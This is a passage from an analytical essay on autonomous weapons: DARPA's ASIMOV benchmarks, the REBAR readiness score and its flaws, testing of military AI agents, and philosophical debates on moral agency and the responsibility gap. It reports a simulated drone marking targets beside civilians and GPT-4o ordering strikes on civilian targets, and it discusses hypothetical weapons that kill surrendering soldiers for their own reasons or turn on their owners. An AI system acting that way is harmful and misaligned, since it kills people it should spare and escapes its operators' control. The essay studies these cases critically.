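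Taking the lowest rating is meant to prevent exaggeration, since a drone's success in fog on a dry day doesn't show that it can cope with rain. But on the same table, this rule also gives an oddly low difficulty of 10 to a flight at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours before noon, if it isn't raining.

The drone then passes or fails each observable. In the example, it passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. For any group of observables, the readiness score is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and the "confidence" is simply the share it passed. (A drone can also gain or lose up to four points for beating or missing a threshold, but the example below leaves this out.)

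### A score that rises when the drone fails

Diller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two runs. One attribute depends on two kinds of behaviour. The first kind has two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second has one, with a difficulty of 50.

In the first run the drone passes everything. The first behaviour scores 30, the lower of 30 and 80. The second scores 50, so the attribute scores 30, with a confidence of 3/3, or 100%.

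In the second run the drone fails the easiest observable, the one with a difficulty of 30. Only the 80 is left for the first behaviour, which therefore scores 80. The attribute now scores 50, the lower of 80 and 50, with a confidence of 2/3, or about 67%. Averaging the two runs gives the final result:

Score: (30 + 50) / 2 = 40

Confidence: (100% + 66.7%) / 2 = 83.3%

The drone did strictly worse in the second run, yet its score rose from 30 to 50. If it had also failed the observable with a difficulty of 50, its score would have risen again:

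| Observables passed | Readiness score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| 50 and 80 | 50 | 67% |
| 80 only | 80 | 33% |

Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, which works if everyone reads both the score and the confidence. A sales brochure that gave only the score of 80 would be accurate but very misleading. Confidence alone can mislead too, because a drone can reach 100% by passing very easy tests.

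Even the two numbers together can hide what went wrong. If a drone passed 134 of the 135 observables, its overall pass rate would be above 99%, although the one it failed might be the rule against marking targets beside civilians. Anyone deciding whether to use the drone would need to see the results for separate attributes. (The team's general formula also needs tidying up. Read literally, it gives the second run a confidence of 100%, because it counts kinds of behaviour with at least one success, whereas the worked example counts observables.)

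### The drone that marked targets near bystanders

The team tried REBAR on a small simulated drone with simple software for finding and reporting military equipment, such as a mobile radar. It ran 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were around, and how close they were. It reported results for five of the 43 attributes.

The drone was good at finding objects and telling enemies from civilians, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in low-difficulty configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

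This result is useful because someone who had tested only whether the drone could find its targets would probably have approved the drone. It also helps to locate the fault, since the drone could recognise civilians and a better camera would not have solved the problem. GPT-4o had a similar weakness in the air-war simulations, where it ordered strikes on targets that the list plainly described as civilian.

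The failure was also fairly predictable, because none of the software's conditions for engaging a target concerns bystanders. According to the paper, the software engages after it has detected the object with enough confidence, viewed it from several angles and given it the same label in consecutive frames. The trial is a good first check of REBAR, since a benchmark that missed such an obvious flaw would be useless, but it doesn't show that REBAR can find flaws nobody suspects. The team tested only one drone, so it is not yet known whether the scores would rank better weapons above worse ones.

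### Weighting military advantage against proportionality

REBAR mostly avoids having to decide how much one value should count against another, because it takes the lowest score instead of a weighted average. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), at the University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract, try to answer that question in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They consider a commander whose computers simulate far more situations than people could judge one by one. People approve the ethical measures before the simulations and choose among the best options afterwards. In between, the computer sets the weight of each measure, based on how informative its variation between situations is to the commander.

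Their invented example compares two scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Protecting the army's own troops is more prominent in the first, and the second is ethically more complex. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking. "Proportionality" is higher when an attack is easier to justify. The first scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. If *w* is the weight on force protection, the scores are:

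Scenario 1: 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*)

Scenario 2: 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

The three ways of setting the weights give different answers:

| Source of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each measure's variation across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How each measure's spread compares with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
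| Difference from an expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two methods favour using the weapon in scenario 1, and the third favours scenario 2. The order changes when the weight on force protection falls below about 0.46, so the first two results are close to reversing.

Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process, but their third method uses that judgement strangely. The expert forecasts how each measure's variation will divide between the two scenarios, and a measure gains weight when the simulation's result differs from that forecast. Proportionality received 93% of the weight because the expert expected a split of 10% to 90% and the simulation produced 20% to 80%. If the expert had forecast the split exactly, proportionality would have had no weight, however much the expert cared about it. Akay and colleagues assume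 that people have already expressed how much each value matters when they set its scale.

More troublingly, Akay and colleagues say that casualties should receive less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between plans that would each kill about fifty people, because the death toll doesn't distinguish them. But it is a terrible way to decide whether to carry out any of the plans, and the paper suggests that a weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire. The paper also assumes that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure things like proportionality, which is probably the hardest part of the problem.

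### Testing AI agents

The drone in REBAR's trial has a narrow job. AI agents are harder to test because they plan their own steps, use other software and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a decision-support system whose agents scan military intelligence and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which are less reliable for AI agents. For example, testers normally assume that the system in the field is the one they tested. But an agent that stores what it learns may later behave differently, even if nobody has updated it.

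Errors can also build up, because each step starts from the result of the last. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A good score on single steps is therefore a poor predictor of performance on the whole task.

Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can satisfy official procedures without justifying confidence in how an agent will behave in use. They think better methods could still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that its behaviour varies by a known amount from run to run. They also want evidence to have an expiry date. Their argument is about methods, and they did not test any agents or measure failures themselves. But they know the field, and Heather Frase's company, Veraitech, belongs to Kitware's ASIMOV team.

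### What the scores measure

According to DARPA's call for proposals, the aim is to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex situations, not how well they detect objects. But REBAR's worked example of ethical difficulty consists of rain, fog, time of day and altitude. These make a vehicle harder to see, but once the drone has seen it, they don't make it harder to decide whether an attack would be ethical. The Taliban funeral was ethically difficult even though the fighters were easy to identify.

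Fog does make fatal mistakes more likely. The team's trial also varied the number and position of civilians, and users can replace the difficulty tables with their own. But even these factors capture only some of what makes a case hard. A boy with a rifle is a hard case even on an empty path in bright sunshine. DARPA planned to include dilemmas and false surrenders in the second phase, and a benchmark that handled those well would be much more impressive.

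The results also depend on values that the testers choose. A drone that detects a vehicle in 55% of frames passes the example test but would fail if the testers required 90%. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. That is a good reason to doubt that a score could measure character, but armies still have to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and the more important question is who draws it. Two of ASIMOV's contractors, Lockheed Martin and RTX, are among the world's largest arms makers. When the magazine asked Asaro whether he worried that such companies might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied that "they do anyway".

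A good benchmark should also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure and predicts behaviour outside the test. DARPA's numerical targets mostly concern other qualities. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to assess 95% of the relevant situations, up from 80% in the first, and return the correct level in 95% of trials, up from 68%. In DARPA's example, repeatability is 60% if 30 of 50 slightly different versions of a situation get the same score. But a benchmark can be repeatable and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low, and the call for proposals doesn't explain how to establish the correct ethical level. An advisory group on ethics and law was to review the results, which helps, though its members may disagree.

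Simulation adds further doubt because simulated civilians do only what the programmers thought of, and real ones may do something else, such as run towards a drone to fetch a child. DARPA accepts that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors detect, and allowed for some field data in the second phase. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering. This is a serious gap because the "governable" principle depends on being able to turn the weapon off.

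An army could check the simulator by flying an unarmed drone over actors who play civilians and surrendering soldiers, then comparing what it marks with what the simulation predicted. Diller and colleagues report no such comparison. DARPA does pay for field tests under another programme, SABER, in which Kitware has a $4 million contract to help test how well battlefield AI withstands hostile attacks (Kitware, 2026).

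### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

ASIMOV's defenders mostly accept that its measurements will be imperfect. Klausutis argued that the work would at least help researchers ask better questions, and DARPA intends to make the resulting tools public. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the Australian project, said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international debate has stayed too general and that researchers should evaluate particular systems. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics at all. Outsiders have to rely on what armies and manufacturers choose to tell them unless there is a public test, which would let critics argue, for example, that a threshold of half of the camera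 frames is too low.

If a drone marks targets beside civilians in a simple simulation, an army has little reason to expect better in a real town and good grounds to keep the drone out of towns. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the simulation may have left out whatever would have confused the drone. A flawed test could do more harm than no test if officials treated a pass as permission to send a drone somewhere they would otherwise have avoided. Manufacturers may also tune their weapons to a public benchmark, but testers can make this harder by publishing the method and keeping some scenarios secret.

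In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects the whole approach. She thinks people should ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons comply with the law. DARPA's ASIMOV programme lends her view some support, since DARPA expects numerical standards to be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy. Wider acceptance would be welcome if the weapons that passed the tests hurt fewer people than the alternatives, but a readiness score cannot show whether they would.

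A warning about bystanders also protects them only if the commander understands it and acts on it. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point are trying software that gives an ethical score to the person using an autonomous weapon. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes exercises in which they learn a weapon's limits, decide how to use it alongside human teams, and then reflect on their reasoning. The software seems a sensible complement to REBAR, though its scores also depend on somebody's view of the right answer.

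The Pentagon's leaders may not want strict tests. In February 2026 they rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let them use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that meaningful safeguards were unlikely. Congress may still require such tests. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved similar language in June, while also urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. Any required tests would need people and money, but the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of the Pentagon's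 2027 budget request, would cut funding for operational testing and evaluation from $336.1 million to $112.4 million.

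## Whether a machine can be a moral agent and act for the right reasons

Even if an autonomous drone met the standard of conduct, passing every test an army could devise in simulation and over real towns, many philosophers would still object to letting it decide whom to kill. They think such decisions should be made by a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for it, and that the agent should act for the right reasons. Whether a drone could qualify depends partly on the definition of moral agency, and definitions range from those an email filter might satisfy to those that exclude small children.

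### What moral agency requires

A drone that searches a road near the front for armoured vehicles and their crews can illustrate the definitions. It holds its fire when it recognises that someone is wounded or surrendering. Between missions, its software uses the images it has collected to adapt to new kinds of camouflage.

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed one of the least demanding definitions of a moral agent. An agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside trigger) and adaptable (experience can change the rules it runs on). If it can also cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent, even if it has no mind. The drone meets this definition, but a landmine doesn't, because it changes state only when someone steps on it. The drone wouldn't meet it either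 if its makers froze the software before delivery, because it could no longer adapt.

This definition lets people identify a source of harm and repair or remove it without first deciding whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders separate identifying the source of harm from assigning responsibility, which they don't attribute to mindless agents. But the drone qualifies as a moral agent partly because it learns about camouflage, which has nothing to do with morality, so we can infer little about its reasons from its being a moral agent in this sense.

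Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, requires more of artificial moral agents, which must recognise the morally relevant features of a situation as such and respond to them appropriately. She places these agents between two of Kant's examples, the merchant who charges fair prices only because it is good for business and the person who charges them out of duty. A drone qualifies if its software classifies a man as wounded and therefore protected, and holds fire for that reason, but not if it spares him only because it attacks upright figures and he happens to be lying down.

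Misselhorn argues that the programmers don't make all of the drone's decisions. A chess program can beat the people who wrote it, so they can't have chosen its moves. She admits that the software still determines each move, but argues that people would also count as agents if the laws of nature determined everything they did. This is a good reason to call the drone an agent of some kind, but it doesn't make the drone responsible. Misselhorn regards agency without responsibility as the central feature of AI systems. She also thinks their moral status depends on human interpretation. If humanity died out, a chatbot that offers help to people in a mental crisis would stop being a moral agent, whereas the last living human would still be one.

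Moor, whose explicit ethical agents resemble Misselhorn's, believes that robots may someday act from ethical principles and not merely according to them, at least in limited situations. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* points out that full ethical agents, his highest category, must be able to account for their choices, and that only adult humans of sound mind currently qualify. Language models have made this ability harder to test for. A model on board the drone could attach a fluent paragraph about protecting the wounded to every decision, but the paragraph would explain the decision only if those considerations had produced it.

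The strictest definitions of moral agency require the capacity to care. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say that a "duty-bearer", someone who can have moral duties, must be able to form intentions, respond to reasons and refrain from acting. A duty-bearer must also have interests of its own and be able to judge when to put other people's rights before them. Skerker and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp what a life is worth to someone else unless their own life matters to them, with projects they chose and an awareness that they will die. A drone can't fear death or enjoy being alive. The philosopher Linda Eggert similarly requires what she calls moral receptiveness, which includes wanting to get a moral decision right and being troubled by the possibility of getting it wrong.

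Awareness of death may be too strict a requirement, since an immortal being with friends and plans could presumably understand why people don't want to be killed. The more basic requirement, that something must matter to the being, is much more plausible, and there is no good evidence that anything matters to the drones now in use. Erskine, in *AI and the future of IR*, thinks it should be uncontroversial that neither ChatGPT nor the Super aEgis II, an armed sentry robot tested in the Korean demilitarised zone, is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders might object to how she uses "moral agent", but they agree that such systems can't deserve blame.

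### The right-reasons argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whose argument about moral rules came up earlier, have a separate objection that would apply even if engineers could write perfect rules. It runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to deploy a soldier who kills only lawful targets but does so out of hatred.
2. It is also wrong to deploy a soldier who kills only lawful targets but whom no moral consideration can move.
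3. A machine can't act for moral reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.
4. So it is wrong, in a related way, to deploy a machine that decides whom to kill.

The first step relies on a character called Racist Soldier. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) recounts how he joins a just war, such as one of self-defence, because he hates the enemy, and kills many of them while obeying all the rules. Most people feel that something is wrong with sending him. Purves and colleagues conclude that soldiers' reasons matter as well as their conduct. A second character, Sociopathic Soldier, feels no hatred but is indifferent to killing, which makes him more like a machine.

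The third step depends on what it means to act for a reason. On one common account, a person acts for a reason when she wants something and believes that her action will achieve it. On another, she acts for a reason when she takes some fact to count in favour of the action. Both seem to require a mind, and probably a conscious one. Purves and colleagues mean reasons that an agent acts on. Madock remarks that machines, strictly speaking, have reasons for their decisions, though not human-like ones. This is true in the sense that something causes those decisions, just as something causes a bridge to collapse.

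Madock's main objection to the right-reasons argument is a thought experiment in which nations agree to settle their wars with robots alone, in a zone without people. Such a war must be permissible because nobody is hurt, yet the argument apparently forbids it because the robots still can't act for the right reasons. He concludes that the argument misses what makes war wrong, which is that people suffer and die.

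I don't think this succeeds. Purves and colleagues object to machines that make decisions about life and death, and the robots in Madock's war make no such decisions. They also allow that other considerations can outweigh their objection, and avoiding all casualties would be a very good candidate.

### The sadist, the conscript and the missile

The analogy between soldiers and machines is more open to objection. A soldier might enjoy killing but never attack anyone he shouldn't. An army would have an obvious reason not to send him, since he might not stop at lawful targets. Even if he were certain to stop there, most people would probably still feel uneasy, but they would be troubled by his pleasure in killing, which a drone doesn't feel. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the right-reasons argument, acknowledge that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act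 for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

An indifferent conscript is a closer match for an autonomous weapon. He wants to go home, fires at the lawful targets his sergeant points out and thinks no more about it. Armies have always used such men, and few people believe that each of them makes a war less just. Good motives may still improve conduct. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that soldiers' virtues matter. That is a reason to train the conscript better, but it doesn't imply that every lawful shot he fires is wrong.

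Skerker and colleagues answer that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not a soldier uses it. The conscript has this capacity, since he might one day look at a man through his sights and realise what he is about to do, and the drone never will. This explains the difference between them better, but it changes the argument, because the wrong no longer lies in the reasons behind a particular killing. The Racist Soldier example no longer helps to explain the wrong, because that soldier presumably has the capacity too.

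Sociopathic Soldier still does, if he really lacks the capacity. Purves and colleagues concede that psychologists disagree about whether psychopaths fail to recognise moral reasons or recognise them but aren't moved by them. It also isn't obvious that sending him would be wrong if he made fewer mistakes than anyone else.

A guided missile has no reasons, and nobody objects to it on that ground. Purves and colleagues can reply that a person chose the missile's target, whereas the drone chooses its own. But this reply implies that a landmine would acquire a moral defect by becoming able to spare civilians. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, so it doesn't choose whom to kill. A mine that could recognise civilians and spare them would be choosing, and without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to the second mine, and add that sparing civilians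 could make it better overall, but the implication is still odd.

### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

A rifle doesn't need reasons because the person who fires it has them, and perhaps the same is true of an autonomous weapon. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the right-reasons argument. As Skerker and colleagues describe his view, an autonomous weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people wrote beforehand. MacIntosh argues that people often act through agents they don't directly control, and that law and morality have long had rules for this. He therefore sees little that is philosophically new in delegating to a robot, as long as its limits don't make it irresponsible to rely on.

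Suppose an officer learns that an armoured column will attack a village. She sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles on the only road there, and it destroys a tank. She has never seen this tank, but her reason for the mission applies to it, and she would have attacked it herself. It seems natural to say that the tank was attacked for her reason. We already think this way about artillery. A gunner who shells a crossroads may have a good reason to kill the soldiers there without knowing who they are.

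The officer's reasons can stand in for the drone's only while they still apply. Suppose the drone keeps searching for three days. By then the column has withdrawn, and the drone attacks a mechanic who is driving one damaged vehicle home for repair. He may still be a lawful target, but the officer's reason no longer applies to him, and nobody has considered whether there is another.

The reasons that transfer may also be bad. If the officer sent the drone because she hated the people on that road, the drone's lack of hatred would not improve her motives.

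Other philosophers disagree about how much depends on this. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow admits that the strongest form of his objection to these weapons works only if the robot itself does the killing, rather than being the means by which its commanders kill. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, Young (2022) considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, but denies that this would justify preferring human troops, even ideal ones. He also thinks the prospect of saving lives gives supporters of the weapons a further argument.

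### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that building a drone with moral agency would make matters worse rather than solve the problem of drones lacking it. His argument relies on the difference between technical and moral autonomy, and he uses the word "autonomy" only for the moral kind.

A weapon without autonomy is not an ethical agent, however sophisticated it is. Machine learning lets it handle cases its programmers never considered, but it still works within limits they set and remains an extension of their will. Bellaby concludes that people stay responsible for what it does, even though they can't control or reasonably predict each decision it makes.

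A weapon with autonomy would be an ethical agent, but it might refuse to fight. It would have to be free to question everything its makers had told it, including whether human lives matter more than other things and whether its own side deserves to win. Unlike a soldier, it would have no natural attachment to its country. If it valued all lives equally, it might calculate that killing its owners would do the least harm overall, or decide that hunger and climate change were more urgent than the war. Bellaby thinks nobody could rely on such a weapon, so an army cannot have a weapon that is both usable and an ethical agent.

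This part of the dilemma seems overstated. Bellaby requires a machine to be able to revise every principle, including the principles it uses to revise the others, and so on without end. No human does that. People start with values they didn't choose and sometimes question some of them, which is enough for us to regard them as autonomous. Autonomous people can also be predictable, and a soldier with firm principles may be the easiest person in her unit to predict.

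Armies also depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, and Bellaby himself says that soldiers should refuse unjustified ones. The soldiers who refused to shoot villagers at My Lai were not defective, and an autonomous weapon that refused the same order would be valuable. A better reason for caution is that software can be copied. If one soldier reaches a strange moral conclusion, his comrades can stop him, but thousands of identical drones might reach the same one at once.

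Real systems may also have the drawbacks of both sides of the dilemma, because an army that gives up on building an ethical agent can still end up with an unpredictable weapon. The language models that refused to plan some military operations but accepted others with comparable violence were inconsistent, and their inconsistency can be explained without supposing that they had reflected on their values.

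Madock describes a related paradox. If a machine could reason morally as well as a person and deserve blame, it would also deserve the moral consideration we owe a person, so sending it to be destroyed would be no better than sending a soldier. He concludes that using such machines would become permissible just when it became pointless. "Pointless" is too strong, because the machine might still be faster or more accurate than a soldier. But an army that wanted robots because it could lose them without regret would no longer have that reason to use them.

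### Machines that do no wrong

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves base their reply on the premise that robots are not really moral agents, according to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter. If so, a robot can no more do wrong than an avalanche can, and it would be a mistake to object that a drone acts for the wrong reasons, or for none. Only the people who build and deploy it could act wrongly. Jenkins and Purves also co-wrote the right-reasons argument, and the two positions are compatible if the wrong lies entirely in the decision to deploy.

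But their reply also implies that rules for moral agents don't bind robots. Many people believe that it is wrong to kill one innocent person deliberately, even to save five. If this is a rule for moral agents, perhaps we should want a robot to produce the best outcome by killing one person to save five. Eggert calls the general problem "perverting permissibility", because an act that would be wrong for a person might become permissible when a machine does it.

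The most convincing answer is that people remain moral agents when they hand an act to a machine. If a gangster trains a dog to attack his rivals, the gangster is the one who does wrong. A programmer who writes "kill one hostage if this saves five" likewise intends the hostage's death, even if she wrote the line months earlier. Eggert suggests focusing on the victims. A rule such as "never kill civilians" can rest on civilians' right not to be killed, whatever we think about the machine's intentions.

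Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reach a similar conclusion to Talbot and colleagues by another route. They reject the idea that we should always program a machine to do what a person ought to do in its place. One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how a machine will behave and may act differently as a result. An armed group might chain hostages to its rocket launchers because soldiers then hold their fire. If everyone knew that a drone would fire anyway, the group would have no reason to take hostages, and the policy might save lives. But the policy would work only while the group believed the drone would fire and cared about losing the launchers. The first time either condition failed, the drone would kill the hostages. I would not want to permit a weapon to fire on hostages because of a prediction about how the enemy will behave.

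### Permissions to harm without rights or duties

Eggert also raises the more basic question of how theories about when one person may harm another apply when the thing doing the harm has no rights or duties. The answer is unclear because these theories usually rest on both. For example, a woman may fight off a man with a knife because she has a right that he not stab her, and he has a duty not to.

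Suppose the drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the farmer driving it. If violating a right always means breaching a duty, and the drone had no duty, it is hard to say how it violated the farmer's right to life. Eggert considers three answers:

- The farmer's death is bad luck, like being struck by lightning. This seems wrong, because lightning isn't something that people build and aim.
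- A right can be violated even if no moral agent is involved, as the philosopher Judith Thomson once argued. Her critics reply that a falling boulder can't be under a moral constraint, so it can't violate a right.
- Engineers can program the drone to behave as though it had duties. This may save farmers, but a drone that behaves as though it had a duty still doesn't have one.

Eggert finds all three unsatisfactory. The simplest alternative is that the people who sent the drone had the duty and wronged the farmer. She doubts that this covers every case, because a weapon might act so independently that nobody could trace the harm to a human breach. Yet someone who releases a tiger into a street seems to wrong the people it mauls, even if the tiger had always been gentle. It is a separate question whether anyone deserves blame or punishment when a weapon fails despite every precaution.

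Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because each side has, in effect, given up its right not to be attacked by the other. They think soldiers give up this right only to beings who can bear duties in return, so a soldier who may kill an enemy himself may not hand the task to a machine. They compare the soldier to an accountant, who may read a client's private papers but may not send them to another firm. On this view, everyone an autonomous weapon selects is an illegitimate target, even an armed soldier in the middle of an attack.

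This explains why someone might accept a long-range missile but not an autonomous drone, since a person selects the missile's target. But Skerker and colleagues base the soldiers' imagined agreement partly on mutual benefit, which may support accepting the drone too. If a drone were much better than a frightened rifleman at noticing surrender, soldiers on both sides might have good reason to include it in the agreement. The argument also works only if the drone is enough of an agent to do the targeting but not enough of one to receive a permission. Someone who sees the drone as a complicated missile will deny that anyone has handed the targeting over to it. Skerker and colleagues accept this for simple weapons, and they don't claim that their objection always outweighs the benefits.

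Misselhorn makes the simpler point that a person who is permitted to do something is also free not to do it. She argues that soldiers may be permitted to kill in war but never have a moral duty to, so a human being must decide each time and take responsibility. This fits Orwell, who was permitted to shoot the half-dressed man and chose not to. It fits less well when a soldier can stop a rocket crew that is about to fire on a crowded city only by killing them, because he may well have a duty to shoot.

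Eggert believes that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. One reason she gives is that we often excuse soldiers who kill innocent people under pressure or with poor information, while a robot can have no excuse. But an excuse only reduces the blame for a killing and doesn't make it permissible, so this argument doesn't show that the rules should differ. Self-defence is a better reason, because a robot at a checkpoint has no life of its own to defend. Its rules should forbid it to shoot at an approaching car unless someone else is in danger.

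## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Even an autonomous weapon with strict rules will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Suppose a colonel sends an autonomous aircraft to attack enemy infantry on a road. Before it arrives, the soldiers lay down their rifles and raise their hands, but the aircraft bombs them anyway. A human pilot who did this knowingly could face trial for a war crime. It is much less clear who is responsible when the aircraft does it, and some philosophers think nobody could fairly be held responsible.

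Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a case like this to argue that armies should not use such weapons at all. His aircraft understands that the soldiers have surrendered and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or because it wants revenge for robots destroyed in battle. No known weapon has motives like these, and today's drones would be far more likely to mistake raised hands for a threat. Who is responsible may depend on whether the weapon killed deliberately or by mistake.

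### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias, the critic of Arkin's governor, described the general problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator of a machine usually answers for harm if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. One of his examples is a toy robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer knew that it would gallop. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does, and he coined the term "responsibility gap" for these cases.

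Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines. Sparrow thinks armies should give up the most autonomous ones, for these reasons:

1. An army fights justly only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the people it kills.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, this person can't be its programmer, its commander or the weapon itself.
3. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

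Sparrow defends the first step mainly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", he writes, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, since prosecutors can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in every war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for its casualties.

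The programmers are responsible if they wrote software to kill prisoners, or carelessly never tested it on people who were surrendering. In other cases, Sparrow gives two reasons to excuse them. They may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes misses a surrender, in which case the army accepted the risk. And an aircraft that learns from experience may make choices that they neither intended nor could predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is weak because, unlike parents, a company designs its product for a purpose, tests it and sells it to an army. The company can refuse to sell an aircraft if it can't predict how the aircraft will treat prisoners.

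Armies prefer to hold the colonel responsible. When an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the shot remains responsible, and Sparrow accepts the same answer for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks blaming the colonel becomes unfair as weapons come closer to really choosing their targets, because the colonel's orders would then influence the choice without determining it. His view is plausible if the aircraft understood the surrender and wanted revenge. If it only misread the scene, the colonel used an unreliable weapon, and the comparison with artillery works well.

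The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that we can punish only something that can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. He thinks machines will probably never be able to suffer in this way. A machine might therefore be autonomous enough that no person is responsible for what it does, yet be unable to bear responsibility itself.

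Sparrow compares this to using child soldiers. A child soldier makes his own decisions, so the officer who sent him doesn't fully control him, but the child is too young to deserve the blame. The example may count against Sparrow, though. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, points out that if the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. Sparrow could reply that the officer is guilty of sending a child to fight, which is different from being guilty of the killings.

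### Whether there is a gap

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), Oimann (2023) sorts the debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She argues that people who deny the gap often answer a different question from Sparrow's. They identify someone who neglected a duty while designing the weapon, whereas Sparrow asks who is to blame for a particular killing. Much of the disagreement is about this distinction, but the two sides also disagree about whether an autonomous weapon is more like a rifle or a soldier.

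Michael Robillard, whose *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the right-reasons argument, thinks an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or something more like an institution, whose decisions are really those of the people who set it up. This seems too simple, since a child is a genuine agent but not fully responsible. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow is wrong to assume that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He also argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

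The Cambridge chapter makes the most persuasive case against a responsibility gap. In its example, a woman with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk when she chose to drive. Similarly, a colonel who deploys an autonomous aircraft knows, or should know, that it may attack people who are surrendering, so she is responsible if it does. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

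Whether someone could have foreseen it depends on how many missions that person is responsible for. Suppose tests show that the aircraft wrongly attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in 1,000. A colonel who sends it out once has good reason to expect no such attack. A ministry that approves 5,000 independent missions can be almost certain of at least one:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

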